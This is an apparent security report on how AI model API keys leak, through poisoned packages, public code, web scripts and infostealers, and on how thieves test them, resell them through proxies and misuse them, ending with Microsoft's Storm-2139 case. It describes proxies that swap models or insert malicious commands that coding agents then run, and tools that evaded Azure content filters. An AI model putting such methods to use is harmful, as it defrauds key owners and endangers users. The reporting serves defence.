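On 17 November 2026, somebody published two malicious versions of agent-framework, the package that installs Microsoft's framework for building AI agents. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* says version 1.26.1 appeared at 20:35 UTC and 1.26.2 followed 33 minutes later. Both were gone by about 21:20, so the second was available for about 12 minutes. Like the later LiteLLM malware, the malicious code in both versions ran whenever Python started.

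*Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the credential stealer looked mainly for credentials to Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and to the services that developers use to build software. Azure sells access to AI models, so a stolen Azure credential may be as useful to an LLMjacker as a model API key.

The second version also targeted the short-lived tokens that GitHub gives automated jobs to identify themselves to other services. Security engineers recommend these tokens because a stolen one soon expires, but malware inside the job can request a fresh token and use it immediately. Trusted Publishing relies on such tokens, so an attacker whose code runs in another company's publishing job might be able to publish a poisoned release of that company's package too.

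According to Aikido, which sells protection against malicious packages, agent-framework has about 190,000 downloads a month. At an average rate, a 45-minute window would include about 200 downloads, some of them of older versions. Aikido warns that "even a 45-minute window adds up", but this attack probably reached far fewer computers than either LiteLLM release, unless many builds happened to run that evening.

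Attackers can also target providers' own software. In May, a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud poisoned more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including version 2.4.6 of the French AI company Mistral's package for calling its models. LiteLLM can also send requests to Mistral, but it was not affected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and doesn't install that package. Gateways can reduce their exposure to such attacks by installing fewer packages.

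In June 2026, 15 plug-ins for JetBrains' programming tools stole developers' AI keys. A plug-in runs inside the program where a developer writes code, and developers often enter a model API key there to use an AI assistant. A malicious plug-in can steal the key before it reaches a gateway, so protecting the company's servers would not prevent the theft.

### Where each chain could have broken

The LiteLLM and agent-framework attacks used similar malware, but the attackers gained the ability to publish in different ways.

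| Poisoned release | How the attacker could publish | Time online | What would have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, March 2026 | Publishing credential stolen through Trivy | 40 minutes to 3 hours; sources differ | Keeping the publishing credential out of the scanner's reach |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0, October 2026 | Unrevoked master key, which led to an owner's GitHub token | 1 hour 43 minutes on PyPI; 2 hours 40 minutes as container images | Revoking the master key in May, or giving the agent platform a token with few rights |
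| agent-framework 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, November 2026 | Unclear | About 45 minutes | Unclear on Microsoft's side |

In the two LiteLLM cases, the most effective safeguards applied well before the release. The October intruder could already change the rules by the time they reached the approval step. If the agent platform's token had been limited to the repositories that the agents worked on, the intruder could have altered only those repositories, even with the master key still valid.

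Operators can't control any of this, but they can decide when to install a new version. All these releases were gone within about three hours, even by the longest estimates, so an operator who pinned their packages and waited a day before installing each new version would have avoided them all. Limiting which addresses a gateway can contact would also have helped, since the malware had to send the stolen data somewhere. A gateway needs to reach its providers and a few other services, but rarely an address unfamiliar to the company.

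Waiting a day conflicts with the need to fix serious flaws quickly. Attackers tried to exploit Langflow's CVE-2026-33017 about 20 hours after its publication, so an operator who always waits a day could avoid a poisoned release but lose their keys to a published flaw. The delay makes sense for routine updates, which fix no urgent problem. When a maintainer announces a serious flaw, the operator can restrict access to the server at once and then install the version named in the advisory rather than the newest one.

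## How model keys leak without a break-in

Many model API keys become public without anyone attacking a framework or poisoning a package. A developer publishes a key by mistake, or a website sends it to every visitor, and a thief only has to copy it. The thief can use the key directly with the provider, so the owner's servers may show no sign of the misuse.

### Keys in public code

A programmer trying out a model may paste the key into the program because it's the quickest way to get an answer. If they then save the program to a public repository, the key goes with it. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 1,275,105 secrets for AI services leaked in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. Over the same period, new secrets of all kinds in public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes to code) rose 34% to 28.65 million.

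GitGuardian scans new public commits, identifying many providers' keys by their format and using machine learning to find passwords and other secrets that have no fixed format. For types of secret that often cause false alarms, it counts a string only if the first copy it finds is valid. It doesn't apply that test to keys with a distinctive format, so its total can include keys that no longer worked.

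Besides model providers, GitGuardian's "AI services" include products for building agents, such as Dify, and search tools that feed results to models. Leaks from this surrounding software are growing about five times as fast as leaks from the main model companies. The 1.28 million figure is therefore much larger than the number of model API keys a thief could have used.

Some of the growth may come from better detection, since GitGuardian added 105 detectors in 2025, many of them for AI services. But it also reprocessed its data back to 2021 with updated software, which should make the years more comparable. Public commits grew by only 43%, so more code can't explain the whole increase. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) calls GitGuardian's count for 2024 "a vendor measurement, not a census", because it depends on what the detectors cover and how they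 treat duplicates. The same applies to the newer count.

GitHub tries to stop these leaks with push protection, which blocks an upload if it contains a secret that GitHub recognises. Keys from new providers can get through until GitHub adds their format. GitGuardian cites the Chinese AI company DeepSeek as an example, having found 113,000 new DeepSeek keys in 2025.

AI coding tools may also have contributed. In 2025, 3.2% of public commits made with Claude Code contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all commits. The gap had closed by December. For much of the year, Claude Code commits were about twice as long as others, so each had more text that could include a key.

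Model keys leak on Gitee, a Chinese code-hosting site, as well as on GitHub. The Hacker News' *26,400 Valid Cloud and AI Credentials Found Exposed in Public Gitee Repositories* (2026) describes a scan of 7.25 million Gitee repositories that found 26,400 working credentials, including keys for DeepSeek and OpenAI.

### Settings files for AI agents

An agent that uses outside tools through MCP needs a settings file that lists the tools and how to log in to them. Some official setup guides tell users to put the key in that file, and users then upload the file with the rest of the project. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP settings files on public GitHub in 2025, of which 2,117 (8.8%) worked when it found them. These included database passwords and keys for search services and AI companies.

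Claude Code can write secrets into a settings file. When it asks permission to run a command, the user can choose "yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code then saves the command, including any password or key in it, so that it can recognise the command next time. The file should stay on the developer's computer, but the rule that excludes it from uploads may not apply if the developer copies the project to another machine.

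The security company Apiiro found more than 100,000 of these files in public repositories, and about 1,100 contained secrets, according to *官方正在修复* from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). After adding older versions, shared settings and saved conversations with agents, Apiiro counted 2,539 real credentials of all kinds in 1,994 repositories. One in ten of the files over 8 kilobytes contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team said in November that the team was working on prevention and considering a built-in secret scanner.

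Agents may also publish keys in conversation. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) examines posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and reports 572 strings resembling API keys from 101 agents. The count is based on pattern matching, so some of the strings may have been examples or made up.

### Keys inside web pages and apps

A browser downloads a web page's scripts to run them, so if a script contains a key, every visitor receives a copy. A key in a mobile app is also exposed, because anyone can download the app and unpack it. To keep the key private, the page or app has to send its requests to the company's own server, which adds the key before calling the provider.

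The best academic measurement of keys on websites is *Keys on Doormats*, by Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026). They searched September 2025 recordings of everything a browser loaded from the home pages of about 10 million popular websites, then checked with 14 service providers whether the keys they found still worked. They confirmed 1,748 working keys, including 181 OpenAI keys found on 256 sites.

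That is only about one site in 36,000, but the true number of leaked model keys is higher because the researchers looked only at home pages and tested keys from only one specialist AI company, OpenAI. They also found 856 strings that looked like OpenAI keys but no longer worked, so about 18% of the apparent OpenAI keys were still usable.

Many of these developers had tried to protect the key by keeping it in an environment variable on the server, where visitors could not see it. But before a website goes online, a build tool usually packs its scripts into a few large files, and a badly configured tool replaces the variable's name with its value. The key then appears in the public script while the source code contains only the name, so a company that scans only its source code would miss the key. Of the keys that Demir and colleagues found in scripts, 62% were in packed files of this kind.

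About a quarter of the OpenAI keys appeared in material that websites loaded from another address, such as a script from an outside supplier. Some of these keys may belong to the supplier, in which case the website's owner cannot revoke them.

### Google Maps keys that gained access to Gemini

For years Google told developers that some of its API keys could be public. The security checklist for Firebase, its service for building apps, said these keys were not secrets, and the instructions for Google Maps told developers to paste the key into their web page. This was reasonable at the time, because the key mainly identified the customer's project that was using the map and did not give access to private data.

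Google later used the same kind of key for Gemini, its family of AI models. A Google Cloud key belongs to a project, and unless the owner has restricted it, it works with every service enabled on that project. Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, explains how that could turn a harmless key into a valuable one:

1. A developer creates a key for Google Maps and puts it in a public web page, as Google instructs.
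2. Months or years later, a colleague turns on Gemini for the same project, perhaps to build a prototype.
3. The key in the web page now works with Gemini too. Google does not warn the developer who published it.

Anyone who copied the key could then use Gemini at the owner's expense and might be able to read files the project had uploaded to it. A key restricted to Maps was safe, but Google created new keys without restrictions by default.

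Leon works for Truffle Security, which makes TruffleHog, the scanning tool that Demir and colleagues used. His team searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 live Google keys that also worked with Gemini. Their owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google itself. One key had been on the public website of a Google product since at least February 2023, before Gemini existed. The researchers used it to request a list of Gemini's models, and Google's server returned one.

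The real number was probably higher. Common Crawl saves a page as the server first sends it, so it misses keys in material that the browser loads afterwards. Demir and colleagues captured that material but did not test Google keys, so their study does not show how many Common Crawl missed.

Truffle Security reported the problem on 21 November 2025. Four days later Google replied that this was intended behavior. A developer who followed Google's instructions exactly could still end up with a public Gemini key without changing anything, although each part worked as designed and owners could have restricted their keys. After the researchers sent examples from Google's own websites, Google reclassified the report as a bug on 2 December. It asked for the full list of keys and began blocking exposed keys from accessing Gemini.

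The underlying fix took longer, and Google was still working on it when Truffle Security published its findings in February 2026. In the meantime, developers reported unexpected charges, including an $82,000 bill that one described on Reddit, according to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026). On 7 May Google started blocking dormant keys. It then announced that from 19 June Gemini no longer accepted unrestricted keys.

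The June change protects the developer in Leon's example, whose Maps key had no restrictions, but not an owner who explicitly allowed one key to use both Maps and Gemini and then published it. Google therefore planned to stop accepting any of the old keys for Gemini in September 2026 and replace them with "auth keys", which work only with Gemini by default.

The old design also makes leaks harder to block. Gemini and Maps keys of the older type start with the same characters, so GitHub cannot tell from the key itself whether it is meant to be public. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) reports that GitHub recognises Google keys but deliberately lets them through push protection. Truffle Security found 33,343 working Google keys in public code, though many may be Maps keys that cannot use Gemini.

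### Malware on a developer's computer

Password-stealing malware, known as an infostealer, takes keys that nobody has published. It often arrives hidden in a pirated program or a fake download. It copies passwords saved in the browser, the cookies that keep a user logged in to websites, and files likely to contain secrets. Developers commonly keep model API keys in plain-text settings files so their programs can read them, which makes the keys easy to steal.

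The poisoned LiteLLM releases installed malware that did much the same. GitGuardian studied the data from a similar attack, Shai-Hulud 2, which spread through JavaScript packages in late 2025. It found 33,185 different secrets from 6,943 machines, and at least 3,760 still worked when it tested them. On average, a working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including settings files, build results and programming tool caches. A developer who deletes the obvious copy may therefore leave several others for the malware to find.

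These figures show how much a thief can take from one machine, but they are a poor guide to the number of stolen model keys. GitHub tokens were the most common valid secrets, and 59% of the machines were automated build servers, not personal computers.

Replacing a stolen key may not be enough after an infection. If the malware also took a login cookie for the provider's website, the thief may be able to get into the account without a password and create a new key. As in the RAGFlow break-in, the owner has to clean the machine before creating a replacement key, but here they also have to end all open sessions.

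### Why deleting a key does not end the leak

When a developer deletes a key from a file, Git, which most repositories use, keeps the earlier version, and anyone can read the key in the project's history. Deleting the whole repository does not remove copies that other people have made, including forks, the linked copies that GitHub users create to work on a project themselves.

Public code and web pages also end up in archives and AI training data. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports 221,303 working credentials in the public datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. A developer who has removed a credential from their own repository may not know that these copies exist.

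The only reliable remedy is to revoke the key at the provider, but many owners only delete it from their site. Demir and colleagues emailed the owners of the exposed keys and checked the websites every day for two weeks. In that time the number of exposed keys fell by 50%, while the number that still worked fell by only 26%. Owners removed OpenAI keys especially quickly, and visible cases fell from 153 to 44. But OpenAI was also one of the services where many sites had removed a key without revoking it.

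Keys can also reappear. Nearly six months after the first emails, the researchers found 1,019 exposures, up from 706 at the end of the two weeks. They think the owners had probably republished keys by accident. For example, if a build tool is still misconfigured, the next version of the website will contain the key again.

An owner may have very little time to revoke a leaked secret. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), an article sponsored by GitGuardian, describes a case that Microsoft disclosed in November. An AI agent searched public GitHub, found a company's login secret and began copying data from the company's Azure key store five minutes after the search started. The secret may have been public long before the search.

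### Why leaked keys stay valid

GitGuardian keeps a set of leaked secrets that worked in 2022 and tests them again each year. In January 2025 nearly 70% still worked, and in January 2026 just over 64% did. The set includes secrets of all kinds, and they leaked before most of today's AI services existed, so the result may not apply to model keys.

The figure also differs greatly from the finding that 18% of apparent OpenAI keys on websites still worked. GitGuardian started with secrets it knew were valid, while Demir and colleagues started with every string that looked like a key, including keys their owners had revoked long before. Neither figure gives the chance that a model key leaked today will still work in a year.

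Truffle Security searched a copy of 224 million public GitHub repositories and, in July 2026, tested the credentials it found. The 543,699 that still worked had been public for a median of 784 days. But the copy dated from August 2025, so even the newest credentials were almost a year old, and the total excludes those that owners had revoked quickly. The scan therefore shows that many old leaks remain usable, but the typical leaked key may stop working much sooner.

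Owners often don't know that their keys have leaked. Of the 53 organisations that acknowledged a warning from Demir and colleagues, 39 had been unaware of the leak. GitHub forwards many leaked keys to the companies that issued them, but it doesn't require those companies to revoke the keys.

Even an owner who knows a key has leaked may hesitate to revoke it, because doing so immediately breaks every program that uses it. Staff can also overlook one key among several, as happened with LiteLLM's master key. Other owners told the researchers that their keys were safe to publish because the keys could only read public data, but several had wider permissions than their owners realised.

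## How stolen keys are tested and resold

A thief who has just copied a few hundred keys doesn't know what they are worth, so someone has to sort them before anyone can use or sell the access. Some keys no longer work, some reach only cheap models, and others may belong to a company account with no spending cap.

Thieves were already using stolen cloud credentials to try to access AI models in May 2024, when the security company Sysdig named the practice in *LLMjacking*. The attackers in that case exploited a software flaw, stole Amazon cloud credentials and tried to use Anthropic's Claude models with them. TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers* describes one of their tools, a script that checked credentials against ten AI services. The attackers also sent Amazon a request that was bound to fail, because the type of error revealed whether the account could use the model without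 creating a charge that the owner might notice.

In 2024 resale was still largely a prediction. Sysdig said attackers could put a proxy in front of a collection of keys and charge for access. It showed an example of such a proxy but had no evidence linking it to the attack. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (September 2024) reports motives ranging from free personal use to selling access to people banned by a provider or to buyers in sanctioned countries. By then thieves were also trying to enable models that the victim's account did not yet have.

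Testing and reselling stolen keys now involves several kinds of specialist. According to Unit 42, brokers sell access to companies' developer accounts, which lets buyers create new keys, turn on models, remove billing limits and disable alerts. In November 2026, Google and its incident-response arm Mandiant published Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), based on break-ins they had investigated. In several of these, according to Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026), the victim had never used the AI services that the thieves turned on, so a company can be a victim of LLMjacking without using AI models at all.

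### What thieves want to know about a key

McCloskey (2026), in *Beyond valid credentials*, examines programs that test stolen Amazon credentials for access to Bedrock. Some of the programs were on servers that criminals had left exposed, and two were scripts on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for analysis. McCloskey works for Datadog, which sells monitoring software.

The programs work in much the same order. They first look up which Amazon account the credential belongs to, which also confirms that it still works. They then request a list of models, often in several of Amazon's regions. A listed model may still be closed to that account, so they finally send the model a short message. The two scripts save the credentials that pass.

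Finding out how much a key can spend is harder. According to O RLY CYBER (2026), a summary of McCloskey's article on a Swedish security forum, some tools look up the account's remaining credits and cap the test reply at a few tokens to keep the cost down, and some look specifically for Claude models. In one of Google's cases, an attacker watched the victim's billing page to see how much the stolen access was costing.

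This kind of code is good evidence of what thieves look for, but it doesn't show how many credentials the programs have tested or what happened to the ones that worked. For one platform, McCloskey had only the code that runs in the user's browser and had to infer the rest.

### Decoys that recorded the first use

hrbrmstr, in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, describes an experiment that measured how soon a thief tries a stolen credential. The author runs a small group of honeypots with a colleague, Glenn Thorpe. They set up the honeypots to hand out settings files containing decoy Amazon credentials.

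Over six days in late August and early September 2026, thieves collected 52 sets of decoy credentials. On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo took 17 of them and, within ten seconds, made the first of 19 attempts to use the cheapest text model in Amazon's Nova family. On 3 September, a machine in Brussels took another set and tried the same model after ten seconds. Amazon refused every model request because the decoys had no permission to use any model.

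The thief also looked for the files where Claude's desktop app and several AI coding tools keep their keys. To avoid notice, the script disguised its requests as traffic from AI companies' web crawlers.

The ten-second figure comes from two thefts, probably carried out by the same script. It is measured from the moment the thief takes the credential, so it doesn't show how long a key can sit in a public file before anybody finds it. The author could not tell whether one person controlled all the machines, or whether the thief meant to sell the access, use it or explore the rest of the account. A second thief showed no interest in AI and checked whether the credentials could send emails and text messages.

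Some researchers have planted working keys to see what thieves do with them, which a decoy that refuses every request can't show. Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes an earlier test with real Amazon keys, in which a script quickly checked the keys and then someone looked around the account in a web browser. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, deliberately leaked an OpenAI key, and others used it to process 100 million tokens with the GPT-5.4 model. This is much stronger evidence of demand than a refused request, though the people sending the text may have been customers of a proxy and not known that the key was stolen.

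### How a reseller proxy works

A reseller proxy does for its customers roughly what a gateway does for a company's staff. The buyer pays for credits, receives a key that works only at the proxy, and enters the proxy's address in their coding tool or application in place of the provider's.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that such a proxy picks an account from its pool for each request and attaches that account's credential. The proxy also records the number of tokens, which a reseller can deduct from the buyer's credits. If one account reaches its limit or stops working, the proxy can switch to another. The buyer may therefore notice nothing when a victim revokes a stolen key.

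Legitimate services use the same arrangement with accounts they are entitled to share, so the design alone isn't evidence of wrongdoing. The software is often the same too. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) identified 17 unofficial services that sell access to well-known models. Eleven of them ran on open-source gateway programs, mainly One API and its derivative New API, which anyone can also use to manage their own keys. Unit 42, which calls reseller proxies "transfer stations", traced large numbers of malicious requests to web addresses running New API. In some of its cases, attackers added an exposed credential to a transfer station within minutes.

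### Where the cheap access comes from

Resellers who pay full price for model access can't offer discounts for long, so some use stolen keys or logins, and the victim pays for the usage. Google calls proxies that bundle stolen keys "LLM Mixers".

Some stolen keys come from password-stealing malware. On 2 August 2026, a criminal group released data from 5,871 infected computers on Telegram as a free sample. Okta, which sells login systems, examined the data and found 24 model API keys that still worked, for Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter. Stolen logins were more common. The data included 561 Anthropic login tokens from 404 computers, and 164 of the tokens had not expired.

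Okta concludes that most of the infected computers held AI-related login tokens, but this depends on counting Google accounts, which appeared on 4,144 of the computers. A Google login gives access to email and many other services as well as Gemini. About 7% of the computers had an Anthropic token, which is a better guide to how often this malware reaches accounts used mainly for AI. Okta also used expiry dates to judge whether the tokens still worked, but providers may have cancelled some early.

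Other resellers open accounts under false identities to claim a provider's new-customer trial. SOCRadar's *Dark Token Economy* describes a chain of suppliers behind these sign-ups. Some collect face videos and scans of identity documents, some provide phone numbers for confirmation codes, and others combine these into working accounts. The provider bears the cost, unless the fraudster also used someone else's payment card.

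ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* reports on an earlier Okta study of services that resold free credits, including sign-up bonuses and credits for startups. One service openly told customers that it pooled accounts with promotional credits, such as the $100 Amazon offered for use on Bedrock.

Free chat websites are another source. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 513 open-source projects that let other programs use this free access. Developers created 93% of the projects' repositories in 2026, and the projects drew on 64 AI services. One project used the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer-support chatbot to answer requests from coding tools. About a fifth of the routes to a model could choose or rotate between several accounts, which lets a user exceed the free allowance of any one account.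 Nearly all the providers' terms forbid at least one of these practices.

Finally, a reseller can pay for a monthly subscription and split it among many buyers. Most subscribers use much less than their allowance, so a shared account costs far less per request than normal access. Sharing the account breaks the provider's terms, but no other customer pays for the buyers' requests.

### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

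*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), published in January 2026 by the security company Pillar Security, describes what the company believes is a complete supply chain for hijacked access, with three stages. Automated programs scan the internet for AI servers that anyone can use. Machines connected to a reseller then test these servers by trying placeholder keys, listing the available models and judging the quality of the answers. The reseller sells access to models from more than 30 providers, advertises on Discord and Telegram, and accepts cryptocurrency and PayPal.

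Pillar Security's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions over 40 days. According to the company's full report, the sessions came from several attackers. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate group looking for MCP servers. The reseller's operation must therefore account for far fewer than 35,000 sessions, although part of Pillar's summary attributes all of them to this campaign.

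The link between the scanning and the testing is partly an inference from timing. The reseller's machines usually tested a server two to eight hours after a public scan found it. Cohen and Fogel accept that the reseller may have run its own scanners or simply watched the results published by public search engines for servers, in which case no partners did the scanning.

The evidence for the last stage is also indirect. Cohen and Fogel describe tests on the decoys, but no request from a paying customer that passed through one. Many of the targets were Ollama servers, which usually run freely available models, so the reseller must have had another source for the commercial models on its list, such as exposed gateways, stolen keys or discounted accounts. Cohen and Fogel make a good case that a reseller was looking for unprotected servers, but it is unknown how much of the access it offered came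 from them.

### What buyers pay and why they buy

Prices vary widely, and they are a poor guide to whether the access is stolen.

| Service | Price | Apparent source of access | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller in Operation Bizarre Bazaar | 40–60% below the official price | Unprotected servers, at least in part | Cohen and Fogel |
| Proxy in one of Google's cases | About $60 a month for unlimited use | A hijacked company account | Sugue |
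| Reseller of promotional credits | 85–95% below the official price | New accounts with free credits | ITPro |
| Unofficial resellers in general | Up to 90% below the official price | Farmed trials, shared subscriptions and other discounts | SOCRadar |

The reseller of promotional credits charged less than the one that Pillar accuses of hijacking servers. A buyer can't tell from a 90% discount whether a company is paying the rest. In Google's case, the proxy shifted almost $1 million in model costs to one such company.

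Many buyers are developers who want to pay less for the newest models. Others can't buy from the provider. OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell access in China, for example, and ITPro reports that Chinese-language offers are larger and more numerous than English ones. Okta thought it highly probable that people in China were using the services it studied to get around these restrictions, because many customers had email addresses from a popular Chinese provider and used VPNs common in China.

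Zhang and colleagues found the 17 proxy services they studied in the code of 187 academic papers, most by researchers in places with restricted access, such as China. Peer-reviewed conferences and journals had accepted 116 of the papers. The researchers used the proxies openly, publishing the addresses with their code.

Other buyers want anonymity. A proxy's operator may accept cryptocurrency and not ask for an identity document, and the provider sees the account owner's name instead of the buyer's. This suits people who are already banned or who plan to do something that would get them banned.

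### What the proxy can do to its customers

A proxy has to read each request to forward it, so its operator can also keep a copy. Encryption protects the text between the user and the proxy and between the proxy and the provider, but not on the proxy itself. SOCRadar considers logs of these requests and answers the most profitable part of the business. Fraudsters can search them for financial and personal details, and developers can use the answers to train cheaper models. As evidence, it points to some training datasets on Hugging Face that appear to come from proxy logs. Outsiders can't measure how common logging is, because a proxy can store everything without changing the answers it returns.

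Researchers can test more easily whether a seller supplies the model it advertises. Zhang and colleagues compared 24 model offerings at three services with the official versions, using a method that identifies models by their typical answers, and 11 failed. On questions from medical exams, Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84%, while the versions from the three services scored about 37%. The researchers warn against applying their results to services they didn't test, but SOCRadar misreports the study as finding substitutions in nearly half of all calls across 17 services.

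*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test on 20 services, using the newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The questions were ones that the genuine model usually gets right and cheaper models often miss. Seven of the ten low-priced services gave noticeably different results from the official model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. At one low-priced service, the model sold as Claude Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% when the researchers used Claude Opus 5 directly through Anthropic.

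With so few services, a gap this large between cheap and expensive ones would appear about 7% of the time even if price made no difference. A bad score can also come from something other than a cheaper model, such as extra instructions that the proxy adds to each request. A good score is only weak reassurance, because in simulations where GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper related model, supplied a quarter of the answers supposed to come from GPT-6 Astra, the test detected the substitution only 4% of the time.

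Buyers may also pay for more text than they sent. For one question that OpenAI counted as 36 tokens, two services reported 4,416. Five services reported at least 4,200 extra tokens per request for one model, and Wu and colleagues could confirm that one of the five charged for them. Many of the extra tokens fell under a cheaper rate for repeated text, but they still reduce the discount.

Buyers of stolen access face the worst risk when they use a coding agent through a proxy. The agent runs commands in the model's answers, so a proxy that alters an answer can run its own commands on the buyer's computer. The proxy can also steal any of the buyer's own keys that pass through it. Liu and colleagues tested 28 paid and 400 free services. Nine inserted malicious code, 17 touched decoy Amazon credentials sent through them, and one used a key belonging to the researchers to take cryptocurrency.

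Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers from the 20 services they tested. This is compatible with the larger study's finding that about 2% of services insert malicious code, since at that rate a random sample of 20 would contain none about two-thirds of the time. Wu and colleagues also chose services that accept credit cards or PayPal, which may be more careful than a free service from an online forum, and they sent simple requests that might not have triggered an attack aimed at agents.

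### How much of the market rests on stolen keys

Unit 42 argues that resellers can't make a profit by buying tokens at full price, "so many operators turn to stolen credentials". The point about profit is sound, but theft is only one way to avoid the full price. SOCRadar emphasizes farmed trials, resold quotas and shared subscriptions much more than theft. Okta distinguishes discount services that break providers' terms from the openly illegal sale of stolen logins.

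These differences follow largely from where each group looked. Unit 42 and Mandiant investigate break-ins, so every proxy they trace has a victim. Okta's first study began with discount services and their sign-ups, which would turn up fake accounts more readily than stolen ones. Hou and colleagues searched public code for projects that use free access, and excluded those that relied only on paid subscriptions or developer keys. The academic tests of proxies don't help much, because they measure a service's output and not which account paid for it. A single proxy can also draw on several sources of access at once.

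Stolen accounts could be a small share of all the accounts in the market and still supply a large share of the expensive usage. Unit 42 says that transfer stations can generate tens of millions of requests a day. One proxy charged nearly $1 million of usage to one of Google's victims, and a reseller of $100 sign-up credits would need almost 10,000 new accounts to supply the same amount.

Nobody has published a figure for either share. Providers could best produce one, since they can see which accounts send requests from a known proxy and which owners later report a theft. The investigations show that some proxies run on stolen access, and Okta's work that others can offer equally low prices without it.

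## Misuse in another customer's name

A stolen key and a fake account may give a buyer the same model at the same price, but a stolen key usually belongs to a real company with a contract, a payment record and a long history of ordinary requests, which a fake account lacks. Providers use this information to decide whom to trust and whom to ban. The thief therefore benefits from the company's good record as well as using the model for free, and the company can be banned for the thief's requests as well as billed for them.

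### How providers enforce their rules

A provider cannot see who wrote a request. It sees the text, the key that came with it and the internet address it came from, and it applies most of its rules to the account that owns the key. Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025), a court filing in a case against alleged key thieves, describes how this works in Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models:

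1. A new customer gives its name, location and contact details, accepts Microsoft's terms and has to meet its criteria for using the service.
2. The customer's programs attach a key or a login token to each request. Filters check the request and the answer for hateful, sexual or violent content and for content about self-harm.
3. A separate system looks at the customer's requests over time, including how often they contain harmful content and how severe it is.
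4. If that system flags something, a Microsoft employee may read the text. Microsoft normally stores requests and answers for up to 30 days for this purpose.
5. If Microsoft confirms the abuse, it emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Severe or repeated abuse can lead to suspension.

The content filters still apply to a thief, because they check the text of a request regardless of who sent it. The measures tied to the account are much less effective. The thief avoids the identity and eligibility checks because the victim has already passed them. The thief's requests count against the victim's record, the warning goes to the victim's inbox, and a suspension shuts down the victim's service. If the victim is the company with the customer-support workflow, its customers stop getting replies because a stranger has been making forbidden images. The thief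 can then switch to another stolen key whose owner has a clean record.

Stolen keys can also help people get around limits on who can buy access and how much they can use. If a proxy uses an American company's key to forward a request from a country where the provider doesn't sell access, the request appears to come from an American customer. Providers also commonly give new accounts low usage limits and raise them as the customer builds a payment record, so someone who steals an established company's key starts with a higher limit.

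Pooled accounts can hide a large project in the same way. Training a cheaper model on a better model's answers requires many answers, and a proxy can spread the requests over so many accounts that none stands out. The training datasets that SOCRadar links to proxy logs don't show whether any of the accounts were stolen.

The provider's records list the victim's account as the source of the misuse. If the thief called the provider directly, the victim may have no records of its own to dispute this. The victim is in a worse position if the thief sent the requests through the victim's own gateway, because they then also come from the victim's internet address. If the operator kept the gateway's logs, they might show which virtual key the thief used.

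Microsoft's customer agreement makes customers responsible for what their users do with the service. It is doubtful whether a thief counts as a user in this sense, and in the case below Microsoft treated the customers as victims. But it did so after its own investigation, which a small company with one leaked key can't count on.

### The Storm-2139 case

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using customers' Azure OpenAI keys to generate prohibited content. It found that thieves had taken the keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft attributes the scheme to a network it calls Storm-2139.

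Microsoft's two main accounts of the network, both from 27 February 2025, differ on how its members got the keys. *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says they collected exposed credentials from public sources, but the complaint says Microsoft does not know exactly how they obtained all of them, so some may have come from break-ins.

Microsoft divides the network into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted the tools and supplied them to others; and users, who made the images. One of the two main tools let users request images from OpenAI's DALL-E model through a simple screen, without writing code. The other was a proxy that passed their requests to Azure with stolen keys. The tools also helped users evade Azure's content filters.

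The complaint names four defendants. According to Microsoft, one appears to live in Iran, controlled the image program's website and code, and had access to stolen Azure keys. Another, apparently in Hong Kong, maintained a version of the proxy for Google's cloud platform and had what look like stolen Google keys. The other two, apparently in the United Kingdom and Vietnam, had stolen credentials and ran versions of the proxy that worked with Azure and with several other companies' AI services.

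Microsoft also identified people in Illinois and Florida but did not name them, to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its claims against the person in Illinois for a similar reason, but can refile them.

The complaint alleges that the network produced thousands of harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities made without their consent. Microsoft left the images, the prompts and the celebrities' names out of its filings to avoid spreading the material, so outsiders can't check the number. The complaint also lists seven unnamed users. Four of them allegedly made images of this kind, but the other three do not seem to have broken Microsoft's content rules and apparently just wanted to use a model without paying for it.

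Microsoft sued ten unnamed defendants in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Its claims include computer fraud, racketeering and getting around the technical measures that protect copyrighted software. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website the network depended on. The filings became public in January 2025.

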